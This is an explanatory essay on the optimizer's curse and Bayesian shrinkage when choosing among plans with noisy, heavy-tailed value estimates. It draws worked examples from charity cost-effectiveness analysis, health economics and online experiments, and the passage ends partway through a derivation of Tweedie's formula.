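# Choosing among plans with heavy-tailed estimated value when estimates are noisy

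## Ranking plans by uncertain estimates

Foundations compare grants, health ministries compare treatments, firms compare investments, and planning software compares courses of action. They usually estimate the value of each option and favour those with the highest estimates. These estimates contain errors, which matter most at the top of the ranking, because an option can get there by being good or by being overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the resulting bias its name. The option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are right on average.

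Choosing gets harder when a few plans appear far better than the rest. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 plans. A typical plan is worth 1, most scores are within a few points of that, and one plan scores 300. If that score is right, the plan does as much good as 300 typical ones and should probably get the whole budget. If the score came from a misread table, the planner would be spending the whole budget on an ordinary plan. What should the planner believe about this plan, and what should it do?

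### True value, estimate and error

A plan's *true value* is the average value, across its possible outcomes, that someone with unlimited time, money and computation would calculate for it. This definition closely follows *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser 2011). *Cost-Effectiveness*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving's account of its methods, gives two examples of a grant worth making: a near-certain return of 3,000 times the money spent, and a 10% chance of a return of 30,000 times. If those odds are correct, both grants have a true value of 3,000 times the money spent. The second grant will most likely return nothing, but that failure would not show that anyone had misjudged it.

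The *estimate* is the planner's figure for the true value, and the *error*, or noise, is the difference between them. Error can come from chance (a small trial that happened to go well), bad data, wrong assumptions, or mistakes in calculation. A misplaced decimal point or a misread table is a *blunder*, and blunders can be far larger than ordinary noise. For example, one published estimate for deworming was off by a factor of about 100.

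Planners rarely see true values. Salisbury, a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, acknowledges that GiveWell typically does not observe the true values of the quantities in its models, so it cannot be sure that its corrections bring it closer to them. But a planner can have some idea of what plans of a given kind are usually worth. The *prior* is the distribution of true values to expect for such plans before seeing this plan's estimate. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, combines the prior with the estimate to produce a revised distribution of true values. The average of that distribution is the *posterior mean*.

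A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that out of every 10,000 plans of this kind, 4 are truly worth 300 and the other 9,996 are worth 1. Suppose also that the planner's method always gives a score of 300 to a plan that is worth 300, but gives the same score by mistake to 6 in 10,000 of the ordinary plans. Then 10,000 plans will produce about ten scores of 300, or one per thousand, which is the situation the planner is in. Four of the ten are genuine. In symbols:

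P(worth 300, given a score of 300) = (0.0004 × 1) / (0.0004 × 1 + 0.9996 × 0.0006) ≈ 0.40

The posterior mean is therefore 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 1, or about 121. The *discount* is the proportion by which the posterior mean falls below the estimate, here about 60%. *Shrinkage* is the movement from the estimate of 300 toward the prior mean, here 1.1.

The right discount for a score of 300 can't be determined from the score alone, because it depends heavily on both the rate of mistakes and the prior. If the method overrates 1 ordinary plan in 10,000 instead of 6, four out of five scores of 300 are genuine, the posterior mean is about 240 and the discount is 20%. If it overrates 36 in 10,000, only one in ten is genuine, the posterior mean is about 31 and the discount is 90%. The prior matters just as much, since with the original 6 mistakes but 24 plans in 10,000 truly worth 300, the discount is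 again 20%.

### Heavy tails

Real plans can have values other than 1 and 300, so a realistic prior spreads its probability over a range. Whether a score of 300 is believable depends heavily on how quickly that probability falls at high values.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, so that a few cases can make up much of the total. In a bell curve, values bunch around the average, and the chance of a value far from it drops off extremely fast. Human heights roughly follow this pattern. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, reports that the tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. City populations, which have a heavy tail, vary far more. In the 2000 census New York had 8 million people, while the smallest town Newman could find in the *Guinness Book* had 52, a ratio of at least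 150,000.

There are two kinds of heavy tail that matter most for valuing plans. In a *lognormal* distribution the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Quantities made by multiplying many independent factors tend to look like this, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend toward a bell curve. Newman thinks that the abundance of North American bird species, which spans more than five orders of magnitude, is probably lognormal. In a *power law*, the chance of exceeding a value x is

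P(value > x) = (m / x)^a

where m is the minimum and a is the *tail index*. A smaller tail index means a heavier tail. (Newman's own exponent, α, describes the height of the curve at x and not the chance of exceeding x, so it is larger than the tail index by 1.) With a tail index of 1.5, the chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum is (1/100)^1.5, which is 0.001, or one in a thousand.

The table compares the three distributions, matched at two points. Each has a median of 1.6 times the power law's minimum and a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding 100 times that minimum.

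| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Chance of exceeding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 in 10^200 |
| Lognormal | 8.5% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| Power law, tail index 1.5 | 3.2% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |

The matched bell curve shows how fast such a curve's tail vanishes, but it is a poor model of most plans because it makes nearly half of them harmful. Of the three distributions, the power law has the fewest values above 10, and it overtakes the others only at much higher values, where there is little data. A planner who has studied a few hundred plans may therefore have no good way to tell a lognormal from a power law, yet the two priors lead to different conclusions about the plan that scored 300. Under the power law, there is about a 9% chance that a batch of 1,000 plans contains at least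 one that is truly worth 300 times the midpoint. The chance is about 1% under the lognormal and practically zero under the bell curve.

A power law has an infinite mean when its tail index is 1 or below, and an infinite variance (the usual measure of spread) when the index is 2 or below. At 1.5, the mean is three times the minimum, but the variance is infinite. The average of any real set of numbers is finite, but as Newman explains, when the mean is infinite, that average does not settle down. Most samples have a modest average, but occasionally one contains a value so large that it dominates the total, so the average of one sample is no guide to the average of the next. The indexes that Newman fits to real data include about 0.8 for the intensity of wars, 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, 1.3 for US city populations and 2.0 for citations of scientific papers.

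Under a power law with a tail index of 1.5, the top 1% of cases hold about 22% of the total value and the top 0.1% hold 10%. This is the best reason not to automatically dismiss extreme estimates. If plans really are distributed like this, a planner who rejects every score that looks too good will lose much of the available value. But very few quantities follow a power law across their whole range, and Newman regards some of the well-known examples as unconfirmed. A power-law prior for the value of plans is a substantial assumption about the tail, where evidence is scarce.

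### How a cost-effectiveness estimate is built

Much of the evidence on how far estimates go wrong comes from global health and charity, where analysts have published *cost-effectiveness estimates* (estimates of the good done per unit of money) for many programmes. Most are built from the three main inputs that Salisbury describes: the burden of a problem (such as how many people die of malaria in a region), the effect of the programme (the share of those deaths it prevents) and the cost of delivering it. The estimate is the burden times the effect, divided by the cost.

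In Salisbury's simplified model of a bednet campaign in Uganda, a grant of $1 million reaches 65,838 children under five, and the nets protect them for 2.0 years. Malaria would otherwise kill 0.6% of such children each year, and the nets prevent 51% of those deaths. Multiplying these figures gives about 400 deaths averted. The model then adds percentages for deaths averted among older people, higher incomes later in life and other benefits, and makes deductions, including a third for the possibility that other funders would have paid anyway. The result is 18 times the value of giving the same money away as cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th percentile of 27. The 75th percentile is nearly four times the 25th, even though analysts have studied the programme closely.

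GiveWell compares unlike programmes in multiples of cash. If a programme is "12x cash", $100 given to it does as much good as $1,200 given directly to people in poverty. GiveWell says its bottom-line figures are always uncertain and does not expect them to be literally true.

Health economists more often count in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. According to WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), the total for a disease is the years of life lost to early death plus the years of healthy life lost to disability. A death 30 years early adds 30 DALYs, and ten years lived with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health adds 2. Analysts then report either a programme's cost in dollars per DALY averted, where lower is better, or the DALYs averted per dollar, where higher is better.

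What an estimate counts also matters. GiveWell (2017) warns against presenting the "cost per item delivered" as the cost of changing a life. Most people who receive a bednet would not have died of malaria without it, so dividing the budget by the number of nets understates the cost of saving a life.

Extreme estimates often come from projects with no track record, whose inputs are guesses about the future. One example from Coefficient Giving is a cheap portable scanner for detecting lead in paint. For the scanner to matter, official bodies have to validate its accuracy, national regulators have to use it, and those regulators then have to get lead out of the paint market. The funder multiplied the probabilities of these steps and estimated that the project would, in expectation, cut the global burden of lead by 0.16%. That is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, or roughly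 $15 per year of healthy life. The project scores about 6,500 on the funder's scale, where the minimum for a grant is about 2,000. If each of the three probabilities were overestimated by 50%, the corrected score would be a little under 2,000, just below that minimum.

### Worth, choice and investigation

People arguing about extreme estimates often conflate how much a plan is worth, which plan to choose, and whether to investigate before choosing. Even a large discount on a plan's estimated value may not change which plan to choose or whether to investigate first.

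The posterior mean is the value we should expect the plan to have. In the example above, it is about 121 for the plan that scored 300.

Which plan to choose depends on the alternatives. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard result that a risk-neutral decision-maker, meaning one who cares only about the average payoff, should take the option with the highest expected payoff, however uncertain it is. If the best rival is reliably worth 20, the planner should still choose the plan at 121, so the 60% discount doesn't change the decision. If the rival is reliably worth 150, the planner should take the rival, even though its score was only half the plan's score before the discount. In public health the rival is often whatever the budget would otherwise buy. *Assessing the potential of HTA to inform resource allocation decisions*,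 a paper on health technology assessment in Malawi, cites estimates that put the resulting threshold there at between $3 and $116 per DALY averted. This range is so wide that the same programme could be good value or a waste of money, depending on which end is right.

Uncertainty matters when deciding whether to investigate first, because information has value when it might change the choice. Suppose a plan has a 40% chance of being worth 300 and a 60% chance of being worth 1. Against a rival worth 20, the planner would choose the plan and expect about 121. A perfect check would let the planner switch to the rival whenever the plan was worth only 1, for an average of 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 20, or 132, so the check is worth at most about 11. Against a rival worth 150, the planner would choose the rival. A perfect check would raise the average from 150 to 210, so it is worth up to 60. The plan is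 equally uncertain in both cases, but the check is worth about five times as much when the choice is close.

Fenwick and colleagues give a medical example. Of three treatments, one has the highest average benefit, 13 units of health per patient. It can still be the right one to adopt today, even though it turns out to be the wrong choice in three of five equally likely scenarios. Knowing the true scenario in advance would raise the average to 15. Perfect information is therefore worth 2 units per patient, or about $47 million for 100 patients a year over five years at $50,000 a unit, and a study that costs more than that is not worth doing.

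Cipriano and Weber (2017), in *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy*, describe an earlier model in which the best policy is to adopt a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it if the benefit is below a lower threshold, and gather information in between. Their own study is about screening for hepatitis C in the United States, where the infection becomes about 11% rarer with each birth year after 1956. Screening will eventually stop being worth its cost, but a new survey of prevalence is of little use while the case for screening is still clear. Cipriano and Weber find that it is generally better to delay buying the information until it is likely enough to change the decision.

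## Why the top estimate is too high, and how shrinkage corrects it

Suppose a planner is choosing among three plans that are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the planner expects a gain and gets nothing. Smith and Winkler use this example and find that the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations.

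Each of the three estimates is right on average. The bias comes from choosing the highest, since an estimate with a large positive error is more likely to be chosen.

The same thing happens when the plans differ in value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the plan with the highest estimate "the pick" and the plan with the highest true value "the best". Then:

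pick's estimate − pick's true value
≥ pick's estimate − best's true value
≥ best's estimate − best's true value

The top line, which is the disappointment, is at least as large as the middle one because the best plan is worth at least as much as the pick. The middle line is at least as large as the bottom one because the pick has the highest estimate. The bottom line is the error in the best plan's estimate. It averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the true values alone determine which plan is best. The disappointment must therefore average zero or more. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased, so it doesn't need bell curves or independent errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a similar proof and adds that the average disappointment is zero only if the planner is certain to pick the best plan.

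Disappointment is therefore smaller when plans are easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler tested this with three plans whose true values are separated by equal gaps, but the disappointments they printed in 2006 were wrong because of an error in their simulation. A reader noticed, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. (Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the uncorrected numbers.)

| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of error | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best plan |
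|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With the correction, the curse appears considerably more persistent. At a gap of 1, the expected disappointment is still more than half a standard deviation, even though the planner finds the best plan almost three times out of four.

### How the disappointment grows with the number of options

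More options mean more chances for a large positive error. If every option is worth the same and the errors follow a bell curve, the expected disappointment is 1.03 standard deviations with four options, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

A rough argument shows how fast the largest error grows with the number of estimates, N. The chance that a bell-curve error exceeds x standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−x²/2), so about N × exp(−x²/2) of the N errors exceed x. That number drops to one when x is about √(2 ln N), which is roughly the size of the largest error. If the errors instead have a power-law tail with tail index b, the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−b), and the same reasoning gives a largest error of roughly N^(1/b). *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2014) derives both growth rates properly.

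For bell-curve errors, √(2 ln N) standard deviations is somewhat too high an estimate of the average largest error at realistic values of N. For ten options it gives 2.1, but the correct figure is 1.54. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives a correction term, along with √(2 ln N) standard deviations as an upper limit on this average that holds even when the errors are correlated.

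The table gives the average largest error for the bell curve, in standard deviations, and the typical largest error for two power laws, in multiples of the smallest value at which the power law holds.

| Number of options | Bell curve | Power law, b = 3 | Power law, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 100 | 10,000 |

Going from ten options to a thousand roughly doubles the inflation in the top estimate if errors follow a bell curve, but multiplies it by more than 20 if they follow a power law with b = 1.5. A planner can therefore search widely without becoming much more overoptimistic, unless they occasionally make enormous errors.

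In the earlier example, one of 1,000 plans scored 300. If every plan were worth 1 and the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the top score would be about 11. Noise of that kind can't produce a score of 300, so either the plan is exceptional or the error came from a source with a much heavier tail, such as misread tables.

These figures assume that each plan's error is independent of the others, but estimates often share inputs. Smith and Winkler mention rival ways of developing an oil field, which may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. Suppose two plans have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the planner will then pick an overestimated plan. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50%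 and the disappointment averages zero. A shared error can still make all the estimates too high on a given occasion, but picking the top plan doesn't make it worse.

### Why noisy plans rise to the top

When some estimates are noisier than others, the noisy ones are overrepresented at the top of the ranking. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The commenter's random draws gave labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of these are higher than 50, and someone who chose the box with the highest label would get 45 coins instead of 50.

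The commenter deliberately made the noisy boxes worse, but the problem also arises when noisy plans are just as good on average. Suppose a planner has ten well-studied plans and ten speculative ones. All twenty true values come from the same bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 40. The errors have a standard deviation of 20 for the well-studied plans and 100 for the speculative ones.

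Estimates vary because true values and errors both vary, and since the two are independent, their variances add. The standard deviation of the estimates is √(40² + 20²), or about 45, for the well-studied plans and √(40² + 100²), or about 108, for the speculative ones. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top well-studied estimate averages about 119 and the top speculative estimate about 216. The highest estimate of all twenty belongs to a speculative plan in about 93% of cases.

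The plans behind those two estimates are worth much less, on average about 105 for the well-studied one and 73 for the speculative one. A planner who always takes the highest of the twenty estimates will expect about 217 and get about 77. The planner would do better to ignore the speculative plans, but only because the two groups have the same spread of true values. If the true values of speculative plans had a standard deviation of 200, the top speculative plan would be worth about 325 on average, and ignoring that group would be a bad mistake.

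### Deriving the correction

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior and to rank plans by their posterior means. When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the calculation is short. Let m be the prior mean, s the standard deviation of true values and e the standard deviation of the error. For a plan with estimate V, Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible true value T by the chance of getting the estimate V if T is right:

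posterior probability of T ∝ exp(−(T − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(V − T)² / 2e²)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and the mean of a bell curve is at its peak. At the peak the slope is zero, which requires

(T − m) / s² = (V − T) / e²

Solving for T gives the posterior mean:

posterior mean = m + w × (V − m), where w = 1 / (1 + e²/s²)

The weight w is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after shrinkage. If the errors are half as spread out as the true values, w is 0.8. If the two spreads are equal, w is 0.5. If the errors are ten times as spread out, w is about 0.01.

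Plans A and B are examples from the two groups above. Plan A is well studied, with an estimate of 100 and an error of 20. Plan B is speculative, with an estimate of 150 and an error of 100. Both have a prior mean of 50 and a prior standard deviation of 40.

- Plan A: w = 1 / (1 + 400/1,600) = 0.80, so the posterior mean is 50 + 0.80 × 50 = 90.
- Plan B: w = 1 / (1 + 10,000/1,600) ≈ 0.14, so the posterior mean is 50 + 0.14 × 100 ≈ 64.

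Shrinkage reverses the ranking and puts plan A ahead, because it lowers plan A's estimate by 10% and plan B's by 57%. Plan B would need an estimate of 340 before shrinkage to tie with plan A. If the two errors are independent, there is still about a 26% chance that plan B is worth more.

The number of options doesn't appear in the formula, even though the curse gets worse with more options. That may look like an oversight, but searching more widely raises the top estimate, and the markdown, (1 − w) × (V − m), grows with it. An estimate of 150 deserves the same posterior mean whether it beat nine rivals or nine hundred, as long as the prior and the size of the errors are known. When all the plans are equally noisy, the expected disappointment from taking the top estimate at face value is

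c × e² / √(s² + e²)

where c is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.85 for three. If all the plans are worth the same, s is zero and the formula gives 0.85e, as in the first example.

Choosing the plan with the highest adjusted estimate doesn't bring the overestimation back. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it should, because the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates. But each adjusted estimate is a posterior mean, which is right on average over the many plans that could have produced the same estimates, whereas an unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated evaluations of the same plan. The planner needs the first kind of average because the planner knows the estimates but not the true values.

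*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this. The estimates determine the posterior means and therefore the choice of plan. Given those estimates, the chosen plan's average true value is by definition its posterior mean, so the average surprise is zero for every possible set of estimates. The planner also chooses at least as well as before, because no other rule can pick a plan with a higher average true value given the same information.

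Shrinkage alone isn't enough when someone has already filtered the evidence. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two situations in Meta's randomised product experiments. ("Winner's curse" is an older name for the same kind of bias, best known from auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the prize.) If Meta tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, the posterior means of the launched changes need no further correction. But if it tests a single change many times and analysts use only the tests that met the threshold for launch, they need to model the filter as well as apply shrinkage. The same is true for a planner who hears only the favourable evaluations of a plan.

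### When shrinkage changes the decision

If all the plans have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, w is the same for all of them. Every estimate moves the same fraction of the way toward their shared prior mean, so the ranking doesn't change. Estimates of 100, 110 and 120 with plan A's prior and error become 90, 98 and 106. A planner who has to fund exactly one plan should fund the same one as before but expect less from it.

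The correction matters more when the planner has to compare the plans with something outside the list. If each of those three plans costs 100 (in the same units), all three appear to at least break even before shrinkage, but only one does afterwards. A foundation with a minimum standard for grants has to make this kind of comparison, and so does a firm deciding whether a project will repay its cost.

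It also matters when the noise is unequal, as with plans A and B, or when the plans come from different populations. What counts is the ratio of e to s, so it is wrong to mark down every noisy estimate by the same rule. Suppose plan B came from a field where true values have a standard deviation of 200, with the same mean of 50. Its weight would be 0.8, its posterior mean would be 130, and it would beat plan A comfortably. Someone who says that plan B is "too speculative" is implicitly claiming that speculative plans don't vary much in true value compared with the errors in their estimates. That may be correct, but the estimate of 150 is little help in deciding it. (Charity analysts have argued for years about whether anyone can supply such numbers for real programmes.)

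### Learning the prior from the options

A planner can infer a prior from the estimates themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so a planner who knows the size of the errors can subtract their variance to find the variance of the true values. Suppose 100 estimates average 50 with a standard deviation of 50, and the errors have a standard deviation of 30. The variance of the true values is then about 2,500 − 900 = 1,600, so their standard deviation is about 40 and w is 1,600 / 2,500 = 0.64.

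There is also a version that doesn't assume a bell curve for the true values. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes a method from the statistician Bradley Efron, which for bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1 uses the formula

posterior mean = V + d/dV log f(V)

where f(V) is the density of estimates around V. The second term is the slope of the logarithm of that density. Above the bulk of the estimates the density is falling, so the slope is negative and the posterior mean is lower than the estimate. The faster the density falls, the larger the markdown. This makes sense, because a steep fall means that there are many more plans slightly below V than above it, and some of the plans below will have landed at V through a lucky error. The planner never has to write down a prior. But a planner does have to measure the slope at V,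 and for an extreme estimate there are hardly any other estimates nearby to measure it from.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out two further weaknesses. The calculated spread of true values is very noisy when there are only a few options. And when one option really is far better than the rest, shrinking its estimate toward the group average undervalues it.

An extreme estimate can also inflate the estimated spread of true values, which reduces how much that estimate is shrunk. Suppose 999 plans have scores averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 3.2, one plan scores 300, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3. If the planner calculates the spread of true values from all 1,000 scores, the score of 300 accounts for nearly all of it. The weight is then 0.91, and the plan's posterior mean is about 273. If the planner leaves that score out of the calculation,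 the weight is 0.12 and the posterior mean is about 37. Neither answer is trustworthy, because both assume that true values follow a bell curve, which is the wrong shape for a population that may contain a few enormous values.

Mudd and colleagues try to deal with this problem at Meta. They first calculate τ, the typical variance of true effects, from past experiments, so the result they are judging doesn't affect it. Ordinary shrinkage would use τ as the prior variance for every new experiment. Their "hybrid" method instead gives each experiment a prior with mean zero and variance (V² + τ)/4, where V is the experiment's result. A result far from zero therefore gets a wider prior and less shrinkage.

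The two methods differ most for extreme estimates. If τ and the error variance are both 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, so 2, 10 and 100 become 1, 5 and 50. Under the hybrid method they become about 1.1, 9.6 and 99.96. The hybrid method never lowers an estimate by more than about 0.9, and the reduction approaches zero as the estimate grows.

In simulations where the prior was exactly right, Mudd and colleagues found that ordinary shrinkage removed the bias and that no other method could be expected to do better. When the true effects had heavier tails than the prior, ordinary shrinkage did badly, and in the most extreme cases it was worse than no correction. The hybrid method beat the uncorrected estimates at every tail weight they tried. They also compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on fresh samples, measuring how far each estimate was from the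 repeat result. The average miss, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with the hybrid method, which is 21% less than the raw figure. The repeat results are noisy too, so even a perfect estimate would not have matched them exactly, and the real improvement is probably larger than 21%.

This is good evidence for the hybrid method when errors follow a bell curve of known width, as they roughly do in a large randomised experiment. It is a poor guide to handling an extreme estimate from a hand-built spreadsheet. The method would barely reduce a score of 300, which is right if an error of that size is practically impossible. But a misplaced decimal point in a spreadsheet could cause such an error, and barely reducing the score would then be disastrous.

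### What the correction is for

The best correction also depends on what the planner wants to know. Berman and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The *selective* winner's curse is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the option that won. The *global* winner's curse is the amount by which it exceeds the true value of the best option available. *Regret* is how much the planner loses by not having picked the best option. They are linked by a simple identity:

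selective curse = global curse + regret

Smith and Winkler's correction illustrates this. In their example with a gap of 1, the best of the three plans is worth 1 and the top estimate averages about 1.22. The global curse is therefore 0.22, the figure they printed in 2006. But the planner sometimes picks the wrong plan, so the chosen plan is worth only about 0.68 on average. That makes the regret 0.32 and the selective curse 0.54, which is the corrected figure. The 2006 figures for other gaps are also correct for the global curse but not for the selective curse.

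Berman and colleagues ran simulations to find which corrections work best for each purpose. One family of methods splits the data, using part to choose the winner and the rest to value it. Lucky errors in the first part don't carry over to the second, so the valuation is unbiased. *Cross-fitting* does this twice, swapping the roles of the two halves, and averages the results. It removed the selective bias best when the options were similar. When the gap between two options was large (at least 0.8 times the standard deviation of individual outcomes), the uncorrected estimate was best, because there was little bias to remove and the corrections added noise.

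The uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret throughout. Splitting the data means choosing with less of it. Suppose a trial has 50 people in each of two groups and the true gap is half a standard deviation. By Berman and colleagues' formula, choosing with all the data picks the worse option 0.6% of the time. Choosing with half the data raises this to 3.9%, and the expected regret rises by the same factor of six. A planner could avoid this by choosing with all the data and using a split only to predict the result, but the prediction would then be for a slightly different rule of choice.

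The pattern was similar when they matched their simulation to data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for online experiments, where 82% of the variations had no effect. Cross-fitting was best for selective bias, shrinkage gave the smallest average squared error when there were few variations, and the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret. But the simulations split people evenly between options, so the estimates were all roughly equally noisy, and shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when noise is equal. The regret result therefore shouldn't be carried over to a list that mixes well-studied and speculative plans, where relying on uncorrected estimates can lead to very bad choices.

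### When the prior is wrong

The proof that posterior means don't disappoint assumes that the planner's prior matches the real distribution of true values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that an ignorant planner will usually choose too wide a prior, since a wide prior expresses ignorance. If the prior is very wide, the posterior mean is almost the same as the original estimate, so shrinkage removes little of the curse.

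For the same ten well-studied and ten speculative plans, the table shows what happens on average to the top plan in each group if the planner believes the standard deviation of true values is 80 when it is really 40.

| | Top well-studied plan | Top speculative plan |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 119 | 216 |
| Posterior mean with the prior twice too wide | 115 | 115 |
| Posterior mean with the right prior, and average true value | 105 | 73 |

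A prior can remove most of the bias and still badly distort the choice between plans. The faulty correction cuts the disappointment from the top speculative plan by about 70%, from 143 to 42, but the planner would still be nearly indifferent between two plans whose real values are 105 and 73.

An error in the other direction makes the planner undervalue speculative plans. If the planner thinks the standard deviation is 20, the top speculative plan gets a posterior mean of 56 when it is really worth 73. Fewer people will fund it, though those who do will get more than they expected. The prior mean also matters most for the noisiest plans. If it is 20 too high, the posterior mean is too high by 4 for plan A and by 17 for plan B, because 86% of the weight for plan B is on the prior.

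Smith and Winkler suggest also treating the prior mean as uncertain, so each estimate moves toward a blend of the planner's prior guess and the average of all the estimates. This helps when the prior mean is wrong, but the planner still needs to know how much the true values vary.

Ben-Haim questions where the probability distributions come from and offers a method that doesn't need them. The planner sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the plan that would still reach it under the largest error, measured in units of that plan's own uncertainty. If the minimum is 60, plan A can fall short of its estimate by 40, which is 2 times its uncertainty of 20. Plan B can fall short by 90, which is only 0.9 times its uncertainty of 100, so plan A wins. If the minimum is above 87.5, plan B wins. The method is reasonable when a planner has a definite target and no idea of the prior, but it doesn't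 estimate what the chosen plan is worth, and changing the target can change which plan it picks.

A wrong model of the errors can be even harder to fix than a wrong prior, because new data may not reveal it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines programs that match refugees to cities to raise employment. Analysts typically fit a model that predicts each person's chance of finding work in each city, choose the matches with the best predictions, and then use a model to estimate the gain. The paper tests this method on a simulated population, closely resembling a real one, in which no matching could beat random assignment. The method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that published studies had claimed for real refugees.

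Splitting the data doesn't solve this. Models with simplified assumptions make systematic errors for certain kinds of people in certain cities, and a search for the best matches will pick out cases where those errors inflate the estimated gain. A second model of the same type, fitted to new data, will tend to make the same errors and so confirm the false gain. A safer check uses only the actual outcomes of people whom chance had already sent to the city the program would have chosen, weighted to account for how likely each assignment was. The simulation doesn't show that the real programs were useless. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind the published studies made new estimates without a predictive model, and those did establish gains.

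## How the tails of value and error set the discount

The shrinkage formula, posterior mean = m + w × (V − m), assumes that true values and errors both follow bell curves. If the prior mean is zero, it takes the same percentage off every estimate, whether the estimate is 3 or 300. With heavy tails, the discount depends on the size of the estimate and can approach 0% or 100% for extreme estimates.

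### One estimate under three assumptions

Suppose a planner estimates a plan's value at 10. The prior is centred on 0, and true values and errors both have a scale of 1. (Scale is a measure of a distribution's width, such as the standard deviation for a bell curve.) The planner is unsure only about the shapes of the two distributions.

- If both are bell curves, the posterior mean is 5.
- If errors follow a bell curve but true values follow a Student-t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, the posterior mean is about 9.7. This distribution looks roughly like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails with a tail index of 2.
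- If true values follow a bell curve but errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1, the posterior mean is about 0.2.

The discount is therefore 50%, 3% or 98%, depending on the tails of value and error. It is 50% when both follow the same bell curve. An estimate of 10 could then come from a value of 10 with no error, which has a probability density proportional to exp(−50), or from a value of 5 with an error of 5. The second has a density proportional to exp(−12.5) × exp(−12.5), or exp(−25), which is about 70 billion times higher. Two fairly large deviations are far more likely here than one enormous one, so the planner should attribute half of the estimate to error.

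A plan with an estimated value of 10 is almost certainly good if true values follow a Student-t distribution and errors follow a bell curve. About 1 plan in 200 is then worth 10 or more, while an error that large happens about once in 10^23 estimates. If errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution and true values follow a bell curve, the estimate is almost certainly mostly error, because about 3% of estimates are too high by 10 or more and a true value of 10 is practically impossible.

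In all three cases the answer lies between the prior mean and the estimate, and the tails determine where. Chambers and Healy prove in *Updating Toward the Signal* that the answer must lie in this range when true values and errors are independent and both distributions are symmetric with a single peak.

| Estimate | Both bell curves | Student-t values, bell-curve errors | Bell-curve values, Cauchy errors |
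|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.7 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 99.97 | 0.02 |

The three assumptions give nearly the same answer for an estimate of 1, so a planner could check hundreds of ordinary estimates against later results and still have little idea which column to use for an estimate of 100.

### Tweedie's formula

The figure of 9.7 comes from Tweedie's formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). The formula has a short derivation, and Efron's method for correcting a batch of estimates also uses it.

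Let p(T) be the prior density of true values, φ the bell curve of the errors, with standard deviation e, and f(V) the density of estimates. An estimate V can come from any true value T combined with an error of V − T, so

f(V) = ∫ p(T) φ(V − T) dT
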